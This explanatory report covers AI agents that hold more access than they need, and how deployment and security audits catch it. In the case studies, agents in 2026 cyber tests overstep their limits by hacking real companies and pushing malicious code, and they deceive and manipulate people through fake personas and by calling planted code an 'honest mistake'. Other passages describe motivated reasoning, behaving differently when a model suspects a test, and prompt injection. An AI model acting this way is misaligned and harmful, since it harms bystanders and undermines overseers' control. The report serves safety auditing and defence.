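# Excessive affordances in AI deployment: access granted on purpose, access exposed by accident, and how audits tell them apart

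## What it means for an AI system to have too much access

An AI system's affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world. A language model used inside a company might have a web browser, a tool for sending email, a database password or the power to approve a payment. An affordance is excessive if the task does not need it, or if it is too dangerous given the system's capabilities. Excessive affordances are most pressing with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, because an agent can use everything it has access to, often with nobody watching each step.

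An AI system can be given too much access on purpose or by accident. A manager might connect a support agent to the whole customer database because a narrower connection would take a week to build. Or an engineer might forget to close a test server, or a password might sit in a file that the agent can open. The manager's decision can be corrected by reconsidering it, but someone has to discover accidental access before correcting it, which requires a different kind of checking.

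Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues' *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which Apollo Research published in November 2023. Apollo is a London organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and for goals that conflict with their makers' intentions. The paper traces the harm an AI system might do back to the system's behaviour, then to the abilities and affordances behind that behaviour, and then to the decisions about training, security and release behind those. It concentrates on catastrophic risks, but its terms apply equally well to a customer-service bot.

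### Affordances and capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues define available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" open to a system. They distinguish these from the system's abilities, which they divide into three kinds.

Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any imaginable affordances. The paper's example is a trained model in cold storage, which has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot even though nobody can chat with it until someone loads it onto a computer and runs it. Contextual capabilities are what a system could do right now with the affordances it has. A model with all the skill needed to browse the web is contextually incapable of browsing if it has no internet connection. Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do after using its present affordances to get more. The paper's example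 is OpenAI's GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could use a browser to find an online calculator and get the sum right.

Giving a model a new tool expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute ones. The expansion can be much larger than one would expect from the tool. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system that can only communicate with the outside world through a single terminal used by researchers. If it were good enough at manipulation, it might persuade them to connect it to the internet. Its reachable capabilities would therefore be dangerous even while its contextual ones were small. The paper does not estimate how capable a system would have to be to persuade researchers this way.

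These distinctions lead to the claim that a system warrants more auditing as its absolute capabilities increase and also, separately, as its affordances increase, because harm depends on the two in combination. A mediocre model with administrator rights over a large computing cluster can do a lot of damage by mistake, while a brilliant model limited to a text interface can do little immediately but may find ways to do more. Increasing either capabilities or affordances expands the set of harmful actions available to the system, so an auditor has more to rule out. The two can vary independently, but according to the paper, they can be expected to rise together in the most capable systems. Valuable models attract thieves, and very capable ones might copy themselves to outside computers. In both cases, the copy ends up with affordances that nobody planned.

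The rule gives a direction but no scale. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that absolute capabilities are difficult to measure, and that behavioural tests can show that a system has an ability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. The rule is more useful for deciding when to audit. Earlier frameworks relied on the distinction between training and deployment. Sharkey and colleagues' 2023 paper treats that distinction as only a rough proxy for affordances, since a model that learns by interacting with real people has access to the world before its release. They therefore recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, such as a public launch, a new plug-in or a looser safety filter.

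### Which audit looks for which excess

The framework names five kinds of audit. AI system evaluations test what a system can do and what it tends to do. Training design audits examine the data, computing power and plans used to make it, and governance audits examine the institutions that build, regulate and audit it. The other two, deployment audits and security audits, deal with access. According to Apollo Research's companion post, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, a deployment audit assesses the risk of letting particular people use a system in particular ways, and of giving the system itself things like internet access or software. A security audit examines the defences of the system and of the organisations that develop, host or interact with it, including how well they have contained the system.

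According to a sentence that appears in both documents, deployment audits are meant to ensure that systems are "not intentionally given excessive available affordances", while security audits should lower the risk that systems get them "unintentionally".

The sentence gives deployment audits, which "aim to ensure", a stricter goal than security audits, which "aim to reduce the risk". That difference is probably right, because someone can list and review every decision about a system's access, but nobody can list every mistake. Computer scientists have long described security as a negative requirement, the absence of all unauthorised use. Proving that it holds would require showing that every possible threat has been anticipated.

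The sentence also covers only affordances a system is given, which excludes any it gains by breaking out of its confines. Elsewhere, Sharkey and colleagues assign that danger to security audits too, so the security auditor is responsible for both access exposed by accident and access the system might gain by breaking out.

The EU has since used the term "affordances" in regulation without separating what companies chose from what they overlooked. The Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has an entry for "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". It lists access to tools and the level of human oversight alongside weak infrastructure security and guardrails that an attacker could remove. A company that signs the code has to consider all of these when it looks for risks.

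### Older roots in computer security

Security engineers had rules against excessive access long before language models. The best known is least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that if somebody suspects misuse of a privilege, auditors have fewer programs to check because fewer hold it.

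A related principle, fail-safe defaults, helps explain why access left open by mistake can stay open for a long time. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it. An error in such a rule usually shuts out someone, who then complains. In a system that allows access unless a rule forbids it, an error tends to let people in. Nobody notices this in normal use, because people don't try to reach things they don't need for their work.

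Organisations have rarely applied least privilege task by task. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), issuing each employee a fresh set of permissions for every task would have taken more labour than any firm could supply, so firms settled for permissions by role. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that judged 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to be over-privileged.

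Agents could make this better or worse. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can in principle work out the right permissions when the task is assigned, and the 2026 evaluation concludes that least privilege for each task is feasible for agents. But agents are valuable because they are flexible, and as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, this tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose user wants a summary of the open issues in one code repository. The job requires two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can open. A narrower token would suit this job, but the next may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after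 that may involve another repository.

The older literature also describes the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates users' code, permission to write files in the compiler's directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user did not.

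The compiler carried authority from two sources, its owner and its current user, with no means of keeping them apart. Tymshare had granted the licence on purpose, and had granted too much: the compiler needed to write one statistics file and could write every file in the directory. Hardy proposed handing a program a token that both identifies the exact file it needs and authorises it to write there. (Security engineers call such a token a capability, a use of the word that has nothing to do with a model's capabilities.)

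Language models are deputies that an attacker can confuse through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model will read. For example, hidden text in a CV might tell a recruitment system to approve the candidate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a website's database through a form. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will find a complete fix.

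The remaining option is to limit what a confused model can do. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and to constrain those tools with ordinary software that does not rely on the model's judgement. The same post includes a rule of thumb from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a model reading an email from a stranger would have no more privileges than the stranger has.

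### Four kinds of access

An auditor needs to compare the access a system has with both the access its job needs and the access somebody intended it to have. Least privilege covers the first comparison, and the sentence about deployment and security audits covers the second. This report uses four terms to make both comparisons explicit. The division is the report's own and is not standard in the field.

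- Needed access is what the task requires.
- Authorised access is what someone entitled to decide has approved.
- Actual access is what the system can use now.
- Obtainable access is what it could get for itself from there.

Actual access is close to what Parkinson and colleagues call effective authority, which is all the operations on resources that an agent can cause a deployment to perform at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server in its reach. The idea of obtainable access appears earlier in a question that Saltzer and Schroeder asked about an imaginary user: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on up. The reachable capabilities of the 2023 framework extend these questions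 to AI systems.

An intentional grant is access that is both authorised and actual. An accidental exposure is actual access that nobody authorised, left open by a misconfiguration, a leaked credential or a software flaw. Acquired access is access that was closed until the system itself opened it. A software flaw can lead to either accidental exposure or acquired access. If the flaw lets anyone query a database, the system already has actual access to it, but if the flaw must be exploited first, access is only obtainable until the system exploits it.

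Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent needs to read one order and refund up to £50. The head of customer service has authorised it to read all customer records, so that no one had to build a filter. The agent can also query a test database that a developer forgot to close after a trial. The machine behind that database runs old software with a flaw that a skilled intruder could use to reach the payments server.

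| What the agent might do | Needed | Authorised | Actual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order for the kettle | yes | yes | yes | no excess |
| Refund up to £50 on it | yes | yes | yes | no excess |
| Read every other customer's records | no | yes | yes | excess by intentional grant |
| Query the test database | no | no | yes | excess by accidental exposure |
| Cross to the payments server through the flaw | no | no | not yet | obtainable; acquired access if the agent does it |

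In a deployment audit of this agent, auditors would start from the access that the head of customer service approved and ask what each item is for. They would notice the access to all customer records, since the agent needs only one order at a time, but they would miss the test database because it isn't among the approved items. In a security audit, auditors would start from the agent's place in the network and test what it can reach. They would find the database and, with enough skill, the flaw behind it. They would also find that the agent can read every customer's records, but might well pass over this because the access matches the policy.

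The table counts whole tools and databases, but an agent can also have too much access within a tool it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names five levels at which to apply least privilege. In the shop's case, the first limits which tools the agent can see, and the second allows the refund tool only at steps that require it. The third restricts the order number and amount the agent may enter, and the fourth restricts how much of the customer's record it gets back, including whether it sees the card details. The fifth applies if the agent hands part of the work to a second agent, which should get only the authority its part requires.

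Authorised and actual access can also diverge when a system's affordances don't match its permissions, a distinction drawn in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a later Apollo Research report (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). A system may be able to reach a social media site and read posts there but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. In the second case, publishing access is authorised but not actual until somebody connects the site. In the first case, actual access depends on how the restriction is enforced. The system has no actual access to publishing if the site's own controls refuse the post, but it does if the only obstacle is a line in its instructions, because the restriction then depends on the model's compliance.

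### Two senses of "excessive"

The 2023 framework gives full administrator access to a supercomputing cluster and unconstrained internet access as examples of excessive affordances, but it does not explain what makes them excessive. Stix and colleagues come closer to a definition. They ask first whether the task requires the affordance and, if it does, what the system could do with it, what harm might follow, and how far permissions can narrow it. An affordance can be excessive on either ground. OWASP, a software-security foundation, uses the term "excessive agency" for much of the same problem.

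The refund agent doesn't need to read all customer records, whichever model it runs on, but how dangerous its access is depends on the model. The open test database is just a source of stray data if the model can do little more than look up orders, but it becomes a way into the payments server if the model can find and exploit software flaws. Upgrading the model might therefore create this danger without anyone changing the agent's access. In practice, the claim that the audit a system needs grows with capability as well as with affordances means that a review of access that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for its replacement.

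Access that an AI system doesn't need is a risk partly because the system may use it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how often language models do this. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the low-privilege tools sometimes failed with temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

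Some of the better models chose higher-privilege tools mainly after setbacks. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 cases, but did so in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The tools were simulated and the researchers engineered the faults, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in a working business, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the result weakens the assumption that agents leave spare access unused. It suggests that an agent is most likely to use it when something else has gone wrong.

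Access that a system needs can also be dangerous. The refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, but if customers find wording that makes it pay every time, and it handles 2,000 requests a day, the shop could lose £100,000 a day. Removing the access would make the agent useless, so the shop would more likely add a guardrail, meaning a filter, approval step or block that limits what a system can do with its access. For example, the shop might cap the daily total or send repeat claims to a person.

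Sharkey and colleagues count guardrails among the things that determine a system's affordances. Their examples include requiring an agent to ask a person before it goes online, spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. Switching off a guardrail therefore gives a system more access. Suppose the shop's payment tool accepts any amount, and a separate check rejects refunds above £50. Without the check, the agent can refund £5,000 using the same tool and password, so an inventory of its tools and credentials would not show the change.

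Whether the excess access is intentional or accidental depends on who switched the check off and why. If the head of customer service did it to clear a backlog, the wider access was granted intentionally, and a deployment audit should have examined the decision. If an engineer disabled the check for a test and forgot to restore it, the access was exposed by accident, and an auditor would have to test whether the check still works to find it. A guardrail can also be in place but do less than its designers hoped. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. An auditor cannot tell from that figure alone whether nearly all the requests were reasonable or the users had stopped reading them.

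## Access given on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests the most capable AI models, partly to learn how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. During one of these tests in July 2026, some of the agents used their internet connection to target real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had deliberately provided that connection, which is the kind of decision a deployment audit is meant to review.

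AISI ran the tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Each agent had to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, working alone over many steps to break into the network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, staff tested seven models over 122 runs to compare a new range with an existing one. Every agent worked in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which served as a sandbox between the agent and the rest of AISI's systems.

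AISI gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters developers normally use to stop a model from doing dangerous hacking work. Developers let AISI do this as a trusted tester, since the filters would hide some of what a model can do. Both settings had been common in tests of frontier models. Open internet access was standard for AISI's own cyber tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

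### What the agents did

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test checked the agent's activity and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. They then reviewed all 122 runs.

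The institute found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. A meaningful rate is hard to calculate from these figures because a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort.

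XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent first tried to solve the exercise by permitted means. When this failed, it concluded that the target network got software from GitHub and looked for related projects. It chose one whose developer had no connection to the test, submitted malicious code to it, and invented several people to press the developer to accept the code. An outside developer then publicly warned that the code was dangerous. The agent called the code an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. It continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process in one run. Anthropic later called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

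As part of the same effort, the agent sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The developer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI says that in several cases the attempts failed only narrowly, and that the outcome depended on people being careful because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

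### Why this was an intentional grant

AISI intentionally gave the agents internet access, and they used it to reach GitHub. No agent escaped its sandbox, and according to AISI none tried to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic attributed three other incidents, in a testing partner's environment, to a misconfiguration, but wrote that in AISI's case the model "had been deliberately given internet access".

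AISI made a second grant of access when it switched off the classifiers, since removing a guardrail widens what a system can do. Either choice is easier to defend alone. A model without filters can do little to outsiders from a closed network, and connecting a filtered model to the internet is ordinary in commercial products. An auditor who approved the two settings separately could easily have missed the danger of combining them.

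AISI points out that the public cannot get these models in the configurations it tested. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model lacks the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the company's generally available model. An invited organisation that connected Mythos 5 to the open internet would come close to AISI's set-up.

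AISI had approved the internet connection but not what the agents did with it. A single permission for internet access includes everything a capable system can obtain once it is online. Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks to create an account, and so acquired access that AISI had not mentioned in its original decision. If the developer had accepted the malicious code, the agent might have gained access to other people's computers as well. The connection also weakened the separation between runs, because agents that AISI had set to work independently could leave each other messages on the public internet.

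### What a deployment audit would have asked

In a deployment audit of this test, auditors would first have asked what the internet connection was for. AISI gives two reasons. The practical one is that the agents needed to download tools. That requires far less than the whole internet, and a short list of approved software sites might have been enough. But the list would probably have included GitHub, which hosts many security tools and is also where the worst conduct took place. Auditors would therefore have had to ask what an agent may do on each site, and perhaps allow downloads while blocking new accounts, messages and uploads.

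AISI's other reason, realism, is a better argument for open access. Real attackers can look up known flaws, read documentation and deceive strangers, so an agent confined to a few download sites may look less dangerous than it is. But the hidden data was inside a simulated network, and the designers intended a solution that involved no bystanders. AISI says it was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the tests in which it asked models with their filters off to hack had the loosest network controls.

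The auditors would also have asked when somebody last reviewed the approval. AISI had weighed the risk for earlier generations of models and found it acceptable, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The connection had stayed the same while the models using it became more capable, so a reviewer looking for changes in access would have found none. Following Sharkey and colleagues' advice to audit every decision that expands a system's affordances might not have caught the problem either, because putting a newer model into an existing test doesn't feel like such a decision. Their rule that more capable systems warrant more auditing does cover it. An approval should therefore name the model it was made for and lapse when a stronger one replaces it.

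AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. It had not been clear that models needed such instructions after alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend. In its technical report, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute acknowledged that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". However, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said that its model's two actions involved using the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. Both accounts could be right, since a prompt can prohibit particular actions without setting general rules for internet use.

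AISI now treats internet access as something that "must be actively justified rather than a default", and Anthropic wrote in October that open access was no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The new rule resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, which refuse access unless there is a reason to grant it. It should work well against access that nobody needs, but it may do less about old approvals, because AISI once had a justification for the July connection too. To address those, someone would have to justify the access again for each new generation of models.

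### Faults that gave no access

Two other faults contributed to the incident without giving the agents any access. In some runs the task prompt was wrong. It listed as off limits a network that the agent had to use for the intended solution, which gave the agent reason to think that it could not succeed within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 received faulty instructions of this kind in 10 runs and tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of them. (These are not the same 10 runs as those with out-of-scope actions on the internet.)

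The faulty prompts created an unusual mismatch in which the agent needed the network and could reach it, but its instructions mistakenly withheld authorisation. An auditor who looks only for too much access would miss this kind of shortage, which can lead an agent to look for unintended routes. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. It does not think the prompts fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed.

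The other fault was that nobody had built monitoring for these tests. The out-of-scope actions began on 25 July, and AISI learned of them three days later from a general security alert. Real-time monitoring of the agents could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner, and AISI is now introducing it. The delay also raised the possibility that similar behaviour had gone unnoticed in earlier tests. According to iTnews, AISI has scanned about 40,000 past transcripts to check.

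### Replaying the attack

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. In the institute's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the worst run from a point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They could do this because a model working on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection supplied realistic responses to the model's actions, so the model could not reach anyone.

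The researchers tested whether the attack resulted from a misunderstanding. In the original run, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them. The researchers removed that wording and then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The attack rate did not change. With all 16 in the summary, Mythos 5 still continued in every replay, counting preparations for an attack as well as attempts.

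The model could draw the right conclusion from the same information. When the researchers asked it directly, it said more than half the time, after about four clarifications, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. For some of them, the gap depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

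A direct order made much more difference than the facts had. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues are concerned that it continued at all, although they note that operators would normally put such an order in a prompt, not a summary. AISI had given its agents no such order in July, and the other 22 replays suggest that one might have helped a great deal. It would not have restricted access, since an agent that ignored it would still have had the same connection.

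The researchers describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. They identified 15 types of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use these assistants and have such a file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments as its attack went on. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, but their evidence is indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

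They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each was a hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and going through an uninvolved third party was a possible workaround. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
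|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer ones did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the incident about as serious as another Mythos 5 incident that it had disclosed in July and analysed in September. Anthropic thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task this time, because it had tried permitted methods first.

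### How much the grant explains

Mythos 5 could not have contacted a stranger on GitHub if AISI had not chosen to provide the connection. But the connection does not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so differently from the other models. Five of the seven models tested in July took no out-of-scope actions. They averaged only about nine runs each, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the simulated scenarios support the same conclusion. All eight models had the same kinds of opportunity in those scenarios, and the share of runs in which they tried to deliver malicious code ranged from 0% to 60%.

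Access still matters, even though the models differ. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of obstacles, such as failing to create an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the obstacles had been easier to overcome. With models that hold back for this reason, tighter limits on access would probably prevent many attacks that the model's own judgement would not.

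The newer models' better behaviour does not show that open access has become safe again. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may be part of the reason they improved. AISI's researchers cannot tell whether it is, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. If the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, they might behave worse in real work. AISI (2026) says that test environments have to prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

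The researchers also reproduced the dangerous behaviour in replays without the real internet, which weakens the argument that such tests need a real connection to be realistic. But this applies only to models that respond to a simulation as they would to the real thing. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. If stronger models keep getting better at recognising simulations, testers will have more reason to use a real connection, but providing one will also be more dangerous.

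The scores also suggest that an approval can go out of date quickly. Across three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of runs with an attempted delivery rose from 0% to 7% to 32%. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% with Opus 4.8 to 60% with Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less in later releases. Someone who had approved open internet access after watching GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would have had little warning of what the next model would do with it.

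## Access left open by mistake: Claude models in a partner's test environment

On 24 July 2026, one day before the agents in AISI's test first went out of scope, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during other hacking tests. AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, whereas the Claude models were connected by mistake and had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

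The tests were capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a security company that assesses unreleased models for several AI developers. Anthropic began searching its test records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents. A later search found a fourth, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September in a much longer analysis that also changed its explanation of the first three.

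### The four incidents

Each exercise had its own fictional scenario. Seven runs led to incidents, and in each of these runs one instance of the model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. The earliest incident happened in January 2026 and involved a preliminary version of Opus 4.6.

| Model | Runs | How it came to leave the exercise | What it did outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | Made its target unreachable by mistake and could not abort the task | Gained administrator access to an outside party's system and read one person's details |
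| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Failed to get the hidden data from the intended target | Broke into a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took data |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Read in an exercise document that staff installed a software package that did not yet exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which 15 outside systems ran |
| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files, then stopped |

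In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious effects. Across the four runs, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In the run Anthropic later studied most closely, the model also downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted an account. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

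Mythos 5 put more people at risk, because it published its package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but until then anyone could have installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. Even so, one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database.

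By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the first three incidents. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Why the open network was an accident

The internet connection was an accidental exposure, since the models could use it and neither company says it had approved internet access for these tests. Anthropic attributes it to a misconfiguration that neither side knew about until the July review. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as "unintentionally made available". The models did not have to defeat any barrier to get online. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* notes that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their environment.

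The route to the internet differed between exercises. Opus 4.7 worked in a container, an isolated software environment, that had a direct connection. The internal research model could get online only by sending its traffic through the machines it was supposed to attack, and the early Opus 4.6 found the same route. Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet. An engineer who checked only the machine where each agent started might have found the direct connection and missed the other openings. Those openings still count as exposures, because the assigned task was to break into the exercise machines and nothing separated those machines from the outside world.

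The organisations' own systems had passwords and other protections, though weak ones, and the models got past these by basic methods. This was acquired access, unlike the connection that someone had left open at the start of each incident.

The shared name in the Opus 4.7 incident was a separate mistake. Irregular normally checks that the companies it invents do not share a name with a real company or website, but the check missed this little-known domain. Irregular writes that the problem came from a single test scenario. That explanation fits the shared name, but Anthropic found incidents in several scenarios, and the name played a part in only one. A different name would have protected that company, but the network would still have been open in the other exercises.

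Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed source who claimed that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, someone at Irregular may have connected it deliberately while Anthropic believed it was closed. The two companies' public statements deserve more weight than one anonymous claim, but the claim fits Anthropic's reference to a "misunderstanding", which would be an odd way to describe a wrong setting. Irregular has also promised to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers to prevent "future misunderstandings". Even if the source is right, Anthropic had not authorised its models to go online.

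### The missing safeguards were a choice

As in AISI's case, Anthropic wanted to measure what the underlying models could do, so it had deliberately switched off the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. The models kept their safety training, so they were not the "helpful-only" versions Anthropic sometimes uses in tests.

Anthropic later ran the classifiers from its public models on the records of the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. The classifiers were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens by the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. They would have prevented the incidents by stopping the tests before they produced any results, which weakens the case for leaving them on.

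Removing the safeguards was therefore defensible on one condition, which Anthropic stated in July: testing without them "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A deployment audit would have found this decision, because it was deliberate, and recorded that it depended on a closed network. But auditors working from the documents would have read in the prompt that there was no internet access, and might well have approved the arrangement. Only a security audit of the network could have shown that the evaluation was not contained.

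Anthropic could have kept some of its filters on and still left the model free to hack everything inside the exercise, for example by monitoring only for connections to the outside world. It has since introduced live monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. In Anthropic's tests, these monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents.

### What Anthropic changed its mind about

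In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The models' written reasoning repeatedly described the systems they attacked as parts of the exercise. Anthropic considered the models' mistake arguably reasonable, because their prompts had ruled out internet access and such exercises often include realistic details. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

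The September analysis withdrew much of this. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic now found two kinds of misalignment, or behaviour at odds with what the developer intends. One was biased reasoning, similar to what AISI's researchers later called motivated reasoning. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

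Fresh copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run, and classified 79% as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. This comparison cannot fully separate bias from trust in the prompt, because the copies had not seen the prompt, which ruled out internet access. If the model relied on that prompt, it had some reason to discount the evidence.

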